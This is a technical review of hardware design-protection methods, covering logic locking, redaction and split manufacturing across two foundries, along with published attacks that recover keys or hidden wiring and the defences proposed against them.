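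Most locks resist attackers who have an oracle or attackers who don't, but not both. Compound schemes combine two locks to resist both, but Karn and colleagues cite a recent attack that separates the locks and breaks them one at a time. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) proposes a stronger combination that uses small ciphers. *K-Gate Lock* (2025) uses several keys, because the usual oracle attacks assume one fixed key. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) examines locks whose key changes as the chip runs. Given the record since 2008, none of these deserves much confidence until other researchers have spent some years attacking it.

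### Probing the key

All the attacks so far treat the chip as a sealed box, but a foundry can open it. Engels and colleagues argue that this defeats virtually every scheme's protection against overproduction. A locked chip needs its key the whole time it runs, so the key stays unchanged in a register. An ordinary cryptographic key is harder to read out because the chip can erase it after use. Foundries already own equipment that can read signals inside a chip, such as fine needles, electron beams and lasers, which they use to investigate failures. They also have the chip's layout, which shows where to look.

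The foundry's other option is to edit the masks. It can cut the wire that feeds a gate and connect the gate to the power supply or to ground, which fixes that input at 1 or 0. Foundries routinely repair defective masks, and a small edit costs far less than a new set. The main drawback is that the foundry should finish the customer's genuine order first. Engels and colleagues inferred all this from known foundry capabilities and did not try the attacks on a real chip. They think a large foundry is unlikely to risk its reputation this way, but many smaller ones make prototypes and short production runs.

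A neural network locked with a key would have the same problem if it ran on the attacker's computer, because the key would have to be in memory while the network ran. Engels and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Locking can create new weaknesses. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* tested three kinds of lock on circuits that encrypt data. A wrong locking key changes how signals travel through the chip, and a maliciously chosen one could expose more than 70% of the encryption key. An attacker who also controlled the chip's other inputs could get all of it.

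### What a lock can guarantee

For most of this period, researchers had no agreed definition of a secure lock. *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) shows that several earlier definitions were impossible or trivial to satisfy. The one published with SFLL, for example, required that no attacker be likely to recover any circuit. No lock can meet that requirement, because an attacker who always submits the same circuit will be right whenever that circuit is the locked one.

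Beerel and colleagues propose a game to test whether a lock is secure. The attacker chooses two circuits of the same size, the designer locks one at random, and the attacker has to say which one was locked. The lock is secure if the attacker can do no better than guessing at random.

One kind of lock, which uses a universal circuit, passes this test even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A universal circuit can be programmed to imitate any circuit up to a certain size. The designer sends the foundry the universal circuit and keeps the program as the key. The foundry receives the same layout whatever the real design is, so the layout reveals only the design's maximum size. However, an attacker with access to a working chip can still learn a simple enough function by querying it.

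This guarantee requires a very long key. There are at least $n^n$ different circuits with $n$ gates, so the key needs about $n \log_2 n$ bits to single out one of them. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is some 21 million bits. With a shorter key, the locked layout cannot become every possible design, and an attacker with enough computing power could tell which designs it rules out. Beerel and colleagues prove that any secure lock with a shorter key must rely on a cryptographic assumption, namely that some calculation is too hard for the attacker. They knew of no existing scheme that used one, so they doubted that any of those schemes met their definition. Their results cover only circuits without memory.

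*Logic Locking Connecting Theory and Practice* (2022) also proves that universal circuits are secure, under its own definition of security, and explores efficient ways to build them. In *Security Analysis of Universal Circuits as a Mechanism for Hardware Obfuscation*, Abideen, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on nine circuits protected this way, with a limit of 48 hours. They broke only the smallest, which had eight cells before protection, in about two minutes. On the others, the attacks that produced a key got about half of its bits right, no better than guessing.

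The protected circuits were 45 to 228 times as large in area as the originals. Part of that increase came from the experiment, which repeated each circuit's logic ten times because many attack programs cannot handle memory. Even so, a design with fewer than 700 cells ended up with more than 200,000 and a key of nearly 80,000 bits. Protecting a whole modern processor would be impractical with anything close to that increase in size.

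### Leaving part of the chip blank

Redaction applies the same idea only to the part of the chip that most needs protection. The designer replaces a sensitive block in the layout with programmable logic, similar to a small field-programmable gate array. The foundry manufactures this area blank. After the chips come back, the designer loads a configuration file, called a bitstream, that makes the area function as the missing block.

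*ARIANNA* (2025) describes redaction as more secure than locking but with higher overhead, because programmable logic takes more space than fixed gates. It automates the choice of which blocks to remove, searching for a combination that keeps the overhead low. *NuRedact* (2026) cuts the overhead further by shaping the programmable area to fit the block it will hold. *CIPHR* hides many smaller pieces of logic.

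These savings weaken security. A universal circuit hides a design because it looks the same for every design of that size, whereas a programmable area that fits one particular block gives the foundry a clue about what belongs there. Beerel and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't show that redaction is secure.

Attackers have made some progress. FuncTeller tries to work out what the missing block does, so that the attacker can write a new bitstream that does the same thing. MANTIS, a machine-learning attack, recovers approximate bitstreams with error rates of 10–20%. A block that gives wrong answers that often would be useless for encryption, but a rival could still learn from it roughly how the design works. ARIANNA's review of these attacks found that some types of programmable logic had resisted them.

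DARPA has supported work on both locking and redaction. Its Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon programme, announced in 2019, aimed to build design software that automatically adds defences against reverse engineering and Trojans. In 2021 DARPA began a partnership with Intel, called SAHARA, to convert military designs for programmable chips into cheaper, faster custom chips made in the United States, with new protections against reverse engineering. The agency also tried obfuscation on a military GPS chip. Kenneth Plaks of DARPA co-wrote an overview of locking and camouflaging with Shamsi, Li and others. The overview describes it as a challenge to develop low-overhead schemes that can withstand the latest attacks.

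## Dividing one chip between two foundries, 2006 to 2018

A foundry that makes a locked chip has the layout of every layer and lacks only the key. In split manufacturing, the designer also withholds some of the layers. An untrusted advanced foundry makes the front end, then a trusted foundry, usually with older equipment, adds the back end. The designer gets modern transistors, and the government needs to clear only the trusted foundry.

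### From a white paper to IARPA's programme

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the method to DARPA in a white paper in about 2006, according to Perez and Pagliarini. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later set up the Trusted Integrated Chips programme to develop it. Polla (2011) presented the plan to prospective contractors that July in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*. He argued that US policy was not keeping up with the big commercial foundries, and that the intelligence agencies needed the best chips those foundries could make, not only what the Trusted Foundry offered.

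The programme's security aims were to keep the front-end foundry from learning what a chip was for and to make Trojans harmless, because any malicious circuit would be "either detected or simply not powered". The second aim presumably relies on power reaching the transistors through the upper wiring, which a trusted plant following the original design would not connect to anything the first foundry had added. This reasoning has a gap, because standard cells usually draw their power from rails in the first metal layer. If the front end includes that layer, a malicious gate placed in an empty space between the rails could get power too.

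Polla acknowledged limits to the first aim. A front end built from standard cells would still reveal some detail of the circuits. A uniform array of transistors would reveal nothing and be easier to inspect for Trojans, but the chips built on it would be significantly worse. He also thought nobody could yet make memory and logic look alike without wasting space, so the foundry could probably tell which parts of a chip were memory.

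IARPA's programme page, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, lists seven main contractors, including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. The official notice of October 2011, reprinted by SAM Daily (2011), set a starting point of 130 nanometres and a goal of 22 nanometres after five years. The starting point was deliberately easy, since the industry had moved on to 90 nanometres by 2005. Several teams' designs were to share each wafer, and Sandia National Laboratories coordinated the work of the two plants.

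### From layout to finished wafer

Designers normally work from a process design kit, a set of files containing a foundry's layout rules and electrical data. For a split chip, they need a hybrid kit that combines the first foundry's rules for the lower layers with the second foundry's rules for the upper ones. Perez and Pagliarini note that it is not easy to find two foundries with compatible processes that are willing to work together.

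The designers also have to choose the split layer early, because ready-made blocks may not fit beneath it. A split after the first metal layer (M1) cuts through typical standard cells, and a split after the third cuts through typical memories. The designers have to redraw any blocks that are cut, which can make the method much harder to use. Once the blocks fit, design software places and routes the complete chip, and the designers divide the finished layout into two files.

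The first foundry makes its masks and processes the wafers up to the agreed layer. In Polla's presentation, this part takes 15–25 masks and the rest takes 1–8, so the untrusted foundry still does most of the work. It leaves many unconnected wire ends on top of the wafer. The second foundry will attach its wiring to these ends, which are known as open pins.

The wafers then go to the trusted foundry, where Nenni (2019), in *Physical Design for Secure Split Manufacturing of ICs*, describes the problems that can arise as "daunting, but solvable". The trusted foundry's metals and protective coatings have to be compatible with the first foundry's. Its printing equipment has to align with patterns that another company printed and focus on them correctly. It also needs a procedure for inspecting incoming wafers, both by measuring them and by testing them electrically.

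After the second foundry has added its wiring, the chips are tested and packaged as usual. This is the first time anyone can test the complete circuit. If a chip fails, it may be hard to tell which foundry caused the fault.

A wafer moves between the plants only once, so the two foundries can work one after the other. Two owners who each held half the layers of a neural network could not train it that way, because every training step sends activations up through the layers and corrections back down. Data would cross the boundary constantly, and both owners would have to work at the same time. Writers on split manufacturing have not drawn this comparison.

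Splitting also gives the designer a new way to catch sabotage. In 2005 the Defense Science Board feared that a foundry might shorten a chip's life by slightly changing the process. Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi (2014), in *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack*, consider such an attack harder to detect than an added circuit. They propose giving some of the front-end parts a test-only back end that connects the same transistors differently, then checking these sacrificial chips for faults or early wear. According to a patent on this kind of test, Justia's *Testing integrated circuits during split fabrication*, the designers can draw the test wiring after the front end is finished. The first foundry then cannot know which circuits to leave in good condition.

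### Where the cut can go

The first foundry must stop after a layer of metal wires, not after the vias that connect one layer to the next. Perez and Pagliarini attribute this to dual damascene, the process modern foundries use to make copper wiring. The foundry cuts a hole for each via and a trench for the wire above it, then fills both with metal at the same time, so one foundry must make both. In a split after M2, the first foundry makes M1, M2 and the vias between them, and the second starts with M3 and the vias that connect it to M2.

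Those vias have to land on wires that another company made. Each via must sit fully on its wire, with a margin of metal on both sides in case the alignment is slightly off. The basic rule is

$$w_{\text{wire}} \geq w_{\text{via}} + 2m$$

where $w_{\text{wire}}$ is the minimum width of the first foundry's top wires, $w_{\text{via}}$ is the minimum width of the second foundry's vias, and $m$ is the margin that the second foundry requires on each side.

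Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wire is 140 nanometres wide and the via is 100. If the second foundry requires a margin of 20 nanometres on each side, the via needs 100 + 2 × 20 = 140 nanometres and just fits. If it requires 30, the via needs 160 nanometres and does not fit. The designer could widen the wires wherever a via lands, but this would leave less room for other wires.

Modern processes have more complicated rules. For example, the required margin can differ from one side to another, and special rules apply near the end of a wire. Foundries also offer several shapes of via. Two processes count as compatible if at least one shape satisfies both sets of rules, but the design software needs a good selection of such shapes to route a chip efficiently. Perez and Pagliarini warn that routing may become impossible if the two processes differ too much.

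### Why a low split costs more

A split after M1 hides the most, but the second foundry must then make nearly all the wiring, including very fine layers. *Concerted Wire Lifting* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 45-nanometre process in which the M1 wires have a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) of 130 nanometres.

| Split after | Finest pitch the second foundry must make |
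|---|---|
| M1 | 140 nm |
| M3 | 280 nm |
| M6 | 800 nm |
| M8 | 1,600 nm |

With a split after M1, the trusted plant does not need to make advanced transistors, but it needs almost the same printing precision as the untrusted one. Polla told contractors in 2011 that the first layers of the back end require the same level of capability as the front end. This weakens the case for the method, which the government turned to because so few trusted plants had modern equipment.

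Patnaik and colleagues recommend splitting just before the pitch increases, after M3, M6 or M8, so an older and cheaper plant can finish the chip. But a higher split lets the first foundry read more of the connections directly from its own layout, and leaves it fewer open pins to match if it tries to guess the rest.

Designers can split high and still hide many connections by routing more of them up through the hidden layers, a technique called wire lifting. Those detours crowd the upper layers and lengthen the wires. Patnaik and colleagues measured the cost on the layouts of four test circuits, choosing the wires at random:

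| Share of wires lifted | Extra area | Extra power | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 21% | 34% |
| 50% | 35% | 29% | 52% |

They then chose the wires more carefully, lifting those that feed many gates. They also controlled the distances between open pins and added dummy wires to disguise short connections. With the chosen wires lifted to M6 or M8, these layouts needed no extra area, used only modestly more power and were only modestly slower. The results come from layouts and simulations, not manufactured chips.

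### The chips that foundries made

IARPA's contractors produced working silicon. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013), an industry column, describes a shared production run for six design teams. GlobalFoundries made the front end, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring. Each team then put something of its own on top, such as Raytheon's image sensor, Stanford's experimental memory, and Bell Labs' layer of optical components.

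In 2015, GlobalFoundries, which had made the front end, took over IBM's plants, including the one that had made the back end. A split protects a design only while the two foundries keep their files separate, so a change of ownership can remove that protection.

Carnegie Mellon's test chips used this pairing of foundries at 130 nanometres, with the split after M1. *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014) compared the method with making the entire chip at the offshore foundry, and found that splitting reduced performance and increased area by a "negligible" amount.

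The largest early demonstration of known size was a field-programmable gate array that Hill and colleagues described in 2013. It had 1.3 million transistors, according to Patnaik and colleagues, while the Apple A7, the iPhone processor released that autumn, had over a billion. Hill's chip was asynchronous, meaning its parts signal each other when they finish a step instead of following a common clock. Such a design can tolerate wires that are slower than expected, so it was an easier test of a new manufacturing method. The chip was also a weak test of secrecy, because the buyer configures a gate array's function after manufacture.

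By March 2016 the programme had reached 28 nanometres. Carl McCants, who managed it for IARPA, told the National Academies workshop that the next phase would combine a 28-nanometre front end with a 45-nanometre back end. He called this "heterogeneous" split manufacturing, which suggests that both halves of the earlier chips had used the same generation of technology. If so, the programme had not yet tried having an older plant finish a modern front end, the combination that makes the method attractive. Patnaik and colleagues also mention a 28-nanometre process that Samsung split between Austin, Texas, and South Korea. It showed that wafers could travel between distant plants, although Samsung owned both.

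Perez and Pagliarini report in their survey that the early trials had close to 0% faults and a performance loss of about 5%. They cite three papers together for these figures, so it is unclear which chip had which result. The 5% loss is also more than the "negligible" loss that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Even ordinary production has some faulty chips, so a fault rate near zero probably means that the split added no faults to a small batch, which is weak evidence about yields in mass production. Patnaik and colleagues wrote in 2021 that concerns about cost and yield were still keeping adoption below expectations.

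### Stacked chips and chiplets

A designer can also split a chip by having foundries make separate pieces of silicon and then joining them. Tezzaron, a company that makes stacked chips, proposed this in 2008. Its *Can you trust your chips?* (2015) argues that untrusted foundries can make the individual layers, because a layer's function is not apparent until the layers are stacked.

*A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four ways to combine pieces. Manufacturers can stack finished chips and connect them with metal columns that run through the silicon. They can bond two chips face to face, so that their wiring touches. They can build a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first. Or they can place chips side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. In this last arrangement,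 called 2.5D, a trusted plant can make the interposer and keep its wiring secret.

Their own design uses face-to-face bonding. Untrusted foundries make both chips, and a trusted plant adds the wiring between them. Even if the two foundries pool their files, they lack those connections. The designer has to cut many connections to make the missing wiring hard to guess, but each crossing between the chips can slow the design and increase its power use. The researchers also considered an attacker at the foundry who has stolen the full netlist and wants to insert a Trojan at a particular gate. If many gates on the wafer look interchangeable, the attacker has to guess which one is the target. On one large test circuit, the chance of guessing correctly was 0.25%.

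The US Army patented a more extreme version. *Post design integrated circuit manufacturing obfuscation* (Levine, Gahoonia and colleagues, 2018) divides a finished layout into separate files, one for the transistors and others for the layers of wiring. Different foundries make the parts, each on its own substrate. Software replaces the original vias with arrays of contact pads so that current can flow between the parts once they are stacked. Designers can work as usual and apply the method to existing chips, but they have to recalculate the timing because signals take longer to cross between substrates. No foundry receives the complete design, but whoever assembles the stack has all the parts, so the owner still has to trust the assembler.

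A working group of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) preferred to divide a chip by function. Its *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) suggests putting the secret logic on one chip and everything else on another. Only the first chip then needs a Trusted Foundry, though development costs more and performance may suffer. The group did not think split manufacturing could replace the Trusted Foundry for secret logic. The Potomac Institute was more confident in split manufacturing and recommended that the Pentagon buy commercial front ends and finish them in its own plant.

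In Germany, Bosch and several Fraunhofer research institutes led the Tech-for-Trust project from April 2022 to March 2025. Factories in different places, including some outside Europe, would make the components, and a trusted plant in Germany would join them. Fraunhofer IZM, one of the institutes, worked on copper contacts 5 micrometres wide, with their centres 10 micrometres apart. The partners' demonstrators included chiplets (small chips that make up a larger system) on an interposer, and a stack of two wafers with encrypted memory. Slight misalignment can ruin many of the larger chiplets, and the industry still lacks standards and design rules for this kind of assembly. Fraunhofer is carrying the results over to a new initiative, the Chiplet Center of Excellence.

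Fraunhofer IZM says the division makes copying impossible, because no supplier can work out the whole system from its own part. This may be true of the system, but a supplier that makes a complete chiplet can still copy it. The contacts are also too far apart to hide much of a chiplet's internal wiring. At a pitch of 10 micrometres, 10,000 contacts fit on a square millimetre. The Apple A7 had almost ten million transistors in the same area, or about a thousand for every contact.

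## Recovering the hidden wires, 2013 to 2026

Split manufacturing keeps a design secret only if the front-end foundry cannot work out the wiring it never receives. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed that, for small circuits, a foundry could work out nearly all of it. Later attacks recovered anywhere from less than 1% to all of the missing connections, depending mostly on the size of the circuit, where the designer split it and what the attacker already had.

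### Guessing from distance

The weakness comes from the design software, which lays out the whole chip before the split and puts connected gates close together because short wires save space, power and time. After the split, the front end no longer contains the wire between two such gates, but the gates are still close together.

The attacker works at the front-end foundry and can easily extract the incomplete netlist. Many of its output and input pins are unconnected, and the attacker has to work out which outputs connect to which inputs.

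There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to connect ten outputs to ten inputs. If the attacker can narrow each output to three plausible inputs, at most $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations remain. In a larger circuit with 100 outputs and three candidates each, up to $3^{100}$ combinations remain, a 48-digit number, so the attacker also needs a way to pick the most likely candidate.

The 2013 attack applied to designs made of separate blocks with few wires between them, and it used three rules to discard candidates. An open input must connect to an output of another block or to one of the chip's external inputs. An output that leaves one block normally goes to only one input in another. No connection may create a loop in which a signal feeds back into its own calculation, because ordinary logic rarely contains such loops. The program then took an open pin, joined it to the nearest remaining candidate, updated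 the netlist and moved on to the next pin.

Researchers usually score these attacks by the correct connection rate, the share of missing connections that the attacker restores correctly. The 2013 attack averaged 96% on a standard set of small circuits. It recovered every connection in the smallest circuit, which has six gates, and 94% of those in c7552, which has 3,513 gates.

These tests favoured the attacker. Designers today often flatten a design, merging its blocks before layout so that software can optimise across them. When another team ran the 2013 attack on flattened circuits, it recovered 42% of the connections in c7552 and less than 1% in b18, a circuit of 94,249 gates.

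### Larger circuits

Magaña, Shi and Davoodi moved to much larger circuits in 2016. Their main example, superblue1, has 847,000 gates, and they split it after M2. They drew a square around each open pin and treated the pins inside it as candidates. The best version centred the square on the gate and got 5.5% of the connections right.

Another version centred the square on the point where the wire had been cut and adjusted its size to how crowded the wiring was. The correct pin was among the candidates 82% of the time, but the nearest candidate was correct only 0.65% of the time. The researchers concluded that distance alone could not rebuild a large design, although it could shorten the list of candidates for a better method.

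The 2013 attack chooses one connection at a time, so an early mistake can use up a pin that another connection needs. Wang, Chen and others chose all the connections together in *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing*, which they extended in 2018. They treated the problem as a flow through a network. Each possible connection has a penalty based on its length, and each output has a capacity, which is the electrical load its gate can drive. The program finds the set of connections that supplies every input at the lowest total penalty without exceeding any capacity.

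The attack also uses two new hints. Routing software normally leads a wire towards its destination, so the loose end shows roughly which way the wire was going. The attacker can also guess the chip's clock speed and exclude any connection that would make the chip too slow to run at that speed. The attack recovered 93% of the connections in c7552 and 17% in b18.

### Learning from other layouts

A foundry may have many layouts from earlier customers that it can use to train a machine-learning model. Zhang, Magaña and Davoodi took this approach in 2018 with a classifier that used placement, wiring, gate sizes and pin types. On superblue1, split after M6, the correct pin was among its candidates 83% of the time, but its top choice was right only about 2% of the time. *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Li, Knechtel and colleagues, 2020) points out that after an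 M4 split, the classifier's lists averaged hundreds or even thousands of candidates per broken connection.

Li and colleagues trained a deep neural network to choose one match for each open input from 31 candidates, which their program first selects by distance and direction. The network receives measurements, such as distances, loads and wire lengths, and images of the wiring around each pin at three scales. It scores the candidates against one another because 30 of the 31 are wrong, so a network that judged each one separately could be right most of the time by rejecting them all.

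They defined the correct connection rate as

$$\text{CCR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i x_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of gate inputs on wire fragment $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the attacker connects that fragment correctly and 0 otherwise. A fragment that feeds five inputs therefore counts five times as much as a fragment that feeds one.

The attacker needs no working chip, only complete layouts produced in a similar way to the target. Li and colleagues trained on nine and used five more for validation. Some of their results show how strongly both size and split layer matter:

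| Circuit | Fragments to connect, split after M1 | Correct | Fragments to connect, split after M3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 231 | 8% | 43 | 86% |
| c7552 | 2,008 | 11% | 296 | 72% |
| b14 | 6,338 | 9% | 2,117 | 30% |
| b18 | 84,292 | 5% | 32,719 | 24% |

On the circuits that both attacks could finish, the neural network averaged 11% after M1 and 66% after M3, compared with 9% and 59% for the network-flow attack. The gain in speed was much larger. After M1, the network-flow attack took nearly four hours on average, while the neural network took 11 seconds. On b18, the network-flow attack had not finished after 28 hours, while the neural network finished in 48 minutes.

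### Attacks with a working chip

In 2018 and 2019, Chen and Vemuri replaced each missing connection with a multiplexer that could select any of the possible sources. The multiplexer settings then act as an unknown key, which the attacker can find with the same SAT attack that breaks locked chips. Extra conditions rule out settings that would create loops.

According to Perez and Pagliarini, every test of the attack, including the one on b18, recovered a circuit that computed the same function as the original. The wiring was identical to the original in seven of the circuits. Where it differed, the recovered circuit might run at a different speed, but a pirate could correct that by drawing a new layout. Chen and Vemuri later made the attack much faster by using distance to leave out unlikely connections.

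Both versions needed an oracle, which an attacker at the foundry usually lacks. The attack is more realistic for a commercial chip that stays in production for years. Knechtel and colleagues suggest it could help someone copy a chip without taking it apart, or add a Trojan while re-implementing an existing design.

The survey omits the layer at which Chen and Vemuri cut their circuits. In Li and colleagues' layout, b18 split after M1 has 33,703 fragments that carry a signal and 84,292 that need one, or 2.8 billion possible pairs. Multiplexers covering all of these pairs would probably be too many for any solver to handle, so Chen and Vemuri presumably cut far fewer wires in their SAT tests. Their complete recovery of b18 therefore does not show that a foundry with an oracle could do the same after a split at a low layer such as M1.

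### What a recovery rate leaves out

The split layer can explain large differences between runs of the same attack on the same circuit. Wang's team reported 93% for c7552. Li and colleagues ran the same program on their own layouts of c7552, and it recovered 12% when the layouts were split after M1 and 50% when they were split after M3. Wang's layouts were apparently split after M4, judging by the copies that Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, received.

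The number of gates can also be a poor guide to an attack's difficulty. Splitting superblue1 after M8 leaves only 1.2% as many open pins as splitting it after M2. The attacker then has relatively few connections to recover, even though the chip is very large, so a high score at M8 is little evidence of how well the attack would work on a lower split.

A stolen circuit may not work even when most of its connections are recovered correctly. In one test on c432, 92% of the connections were right, but the rebuilt circuit got 23% of its output bits wrong. In c7552, 98% were right and only 1.6% of the output bits were wrong. Wires differ in how many outputs they affect.

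Without an oracle, the attacker cannot easily tell which guesses are wrong. If each of $n$ guesses is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. At 96% accuracy, that is about 66% for ten connections but less than 2% for 100. Real guesses are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but an attacker with high average accuracy can still end up with a broken design.

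An attacker may not need to recover every wire. If a chip contains several copies of the same block, recovering one copy could help correct the others. Perez and Pagliarini found no agreement among researchers on how useful a partly recovered netlist is.

One wrong wire can ruin a chip, whereas a neural network often still works when many of its weights are slightly off. Someone who had part of a model could therefore benefit from an approximate replacement for the missing part, so a low rate of exact recovery may protect a model less than it protects a chip. None of the attack papers makes this comparison with AI.

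### Moving gates and hiding wires

Most defences remove or falsify the hints that the software leaves. Perez and Pagliarini collected the following results, all from proximity attacks of one kind or another:

| Defence | Circuit | Correct without it | Correct with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping pins between blocks (2013) | c7552 | 94% | 91% | Not reported |
| Moving selected gates (2018) | b18 | 15% | 14–17% | 1–8% more wire |
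| Detours and decoys (2017) | c432 | 92% | 79% | 3% more wire |
| Lifting and extending wires (2017) | b18 | 12% | 3% | 5% more wire |
| Lifting chosen wires (2018) | c7552 | 98% | 0% | 17% area, 9% power |
| Misleading netlist (2018) | c7552 | 94% | 0% | About 10% overall |

Pin swapping changes which block pins sit close together, but most of the old hints remain. Moving selected gates did little better, and two of its three versions made b18 slightly easier to attack. Detours lengthen a wire's path so that its loose end is no longer near the right pin. If the right pin would still be the nearest, the designer can add a decoy wire that ends even closer and leads the attacker to the wrong match.

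Patnaik and colleagues obtained the two scores of 0% with two different defences. The first is their selective wire lifting. In the second, they swap some connections in the netlist before giving it to the layout software, which then optimises the wrong circuit and places the wrong gates side by side. The back end reroutes the wires to restore the real design, so the hints left in the front end describe the wrong circuit.

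A score of 0% covers only the connections that the designer protected, and tests of this kind cannot rule out a better attack. The foundry still has all the wires in the front end, and with the lifting method, the attacker's netlist shared an average of about 30% of its structure with the original across seven small circuits. For larger circuits, Patnaik and colleagues had measured the overhead of lifting but had not published attack results when Perez and Pagliarini wrote their survey.

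Memory needs separate treatment because its regular structure is easy to recognise. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that software can identify the repeated cells in a memory block and infer the missing wires from how memories are normally built. They proposed making the surrounding circuits irregular and building them from ordinary logic cells. Their split test memory took up 75% of the area of a conventional one and used 88% of the power, but these savings came from tailoring it to its application, which was not done for the conventional memory.

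Another team made the cells of an adder harder to tell apart by making their size and spacing more uniform and filling the gaps with dummies. In simulation, this made the adder 55% larger and 14% slower.

### Measuring how much the layout reveals

Testing a defence against today's attacks says little about tomorrow's. Sengupta and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much information the layout contains, whatever program the attacker uses. For any pair of gates, let $X$ be 1 if they are connected and 0 if not, and let $D$ be the distance between them. The mutual information is

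$$I(X;D) = H[X] - H[X|D]$$

Here $H[X]$ is the attacker's uncertainty about whether two gates are connected, measured in bits, and $H[X|D]$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance. If the result is zero, knowing the distance does not reduce the attacker's uncertainty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of all pairs are connected. The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits per pair. Now suppose 20% of the pairs are close together and 45% of those are connected, while only 1.25% of the distant pairs are. Knowing the distance lowers the uncertainty to 0.28 bits, so the layout reveals about 0.19 bits per pair. If the designer scatters the gates at random, 10% of both the close and the distant pairs will be connected, and the amount revealed falls to zero.

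Random placement cut the mutual information by 97% in their tests, but it raised layout overhead by up to 600%, so they looked for ways to get most of the benefit with less overhead. One method colours the gates so that no two connected gates share a colour, then places each colour in its own area, so neighbouring gates within an area are never directly connected. Another method groups gates by type, since gates of the same type seldom connect to each other.

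Both methods cut the mutual information by almost 90%. Averaged across the methods, the network-flow attack found about a fifth as many correct connections as in ordinary layouts when the chip was split after M1, and a little over half as many when it was split after M3. The colouring method and the simpler form of grouping by type made chips about 60% larger. The new methods raised power use by about 50% on average and delay by less than 18%. Perez and Pagliarini list the overheads as under 10%, which does not match the original paper.

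The measure is limited because it considers gates two at a time and uses only the distance between them, while the network-flow attack also uses load, direction and timing. When distances are measured between gates, it applies best to a split after M1. For a higher split, the designer would have to measure the distances between open pins instead, because the visible wires bring those pins closer together again. With a split after M6, random placement was easier to attack than an ordinary layout.

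### When the attacker already has the netlist

Some attackers already have the full netlist and want to add a Trojan at a particular gate. Perez and Pagliarini think split manufacturing is almost pointless against them, because an insider who leaked the netlist could have leaked the whole layout too. It does little to keep the design secret in that case, but it can still hinder tampering, because the foundry has to find the target gate in its half of the layout before it can sabotage the chips it is making. An attacker doesn't need a leak if the design is public, as with the Ibex processor core.

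In 2013, Imeson, Emtenan, Garg and Tripunitara proposed k-security, a measure of protection against an attacker who has the complete netlist. The attacker compares it with the partial netlist visible in the front end and tries to work out which gate is which. A layout is k-secure if every gate is indistinguishable from at least $k - 1$ others, given the gate types and the visible wires.

Suppose a netlist contains four identical NAND gates, and the attacker wants the one that controls access to an encryption key. If the designer hides all the gates' wires, any of the four could be the target, so $k = 4$. If the wire from the target to a distinctive neighbour stays visible, the attacker can identify the target, so $k = 1$.

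An attacker who chooses one of $k$ possible gates has a $1/k$ chance of hitting the target. They could instead put a Trojan at all $k$ gates, but that takes more space and should be easier to detect. The $1/k$ guarantee follows from the definition and does not depend on the attack program used.

The method adds a lot of wire and delay, though. In c432, which has only 160 gates, hiding every wire gave $k = 48$ but required 477% more wire. Sengupta and colleagues put the method's added delay at about 200%. Even with every wire hidden, gates still differ by type, so $k$ cannot exceed the number of gates of the rarest type. M. Li, B. Yu and others avoided this limit by adding dummy gates and wires. For one small circuit, they reached $k = 15$ with 18% more area and 180% more wire, and $k = 25$ with 58% more area and 295% more wire.

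According to Knechtel and colleagues, another team challenged even this guarantee in 2019 by matching patterns in the layout. The definition treats the chip as a diagram of gates and connections, but the foundry also sees where each gate sits. Two gates that are interchangeable in the diagram may have very different surroundings on the silicon.

### A key in the hidden wiring

Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, combined splitting with logic locking. They added key gates to the circuit and connected each one to a cell that outputs a constant 1 or 0. The wires between these cells and the key gates run entirely through the back end. The front-end foundry can see the key gates and the randomly scattered constant cells, but not which cell connects to which gate.

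The usual hints do not help with these wires. The constant cells have random positions, the wires have no visible stubs in the lower layers, and a constant signal has no timing to get wrong. If the attacker can guess each key bit with a probability of at most $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, the chance of getting all $k$ bits right is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right)^k$$

Here $k$ is the length of the key. With 128 bits and no useful hints, the chance is about 3 in $10^{39}$.

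The researchers describe this as the first formally secure scheme against an attacker who does not already have the netlist, but their theorem covers only an attacker who uses the network-flow method. They argue that future attacks would also find no hints, but they do not prove this. They also assume that the locked circuit does not reveal the key, which is a significant assumption because their lock works much like SFLL, whose keys the FALL attack recovered without a working chip. In 2019, Knechtel and colleagues knew of no attack on this variant, but they still called provably secure split manufacturing an open problem.

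In tests on circuits with tens of thousands of gates, the network-flow attack correctly guessed 51% of the key bits for an M4 split and 54% for an M6 split. The second figure is slightly higher than chance would normally produce over six 128-bit keys, but too low to help find a whole key. The researchers then tried a million random keys, assuming the attacker had already recovered every ordinary wire. Every resulting circuit made errors. This confirms that wrong keys damage the circuit, although a million is a negligible share of the $2^{128}$ possible keys.

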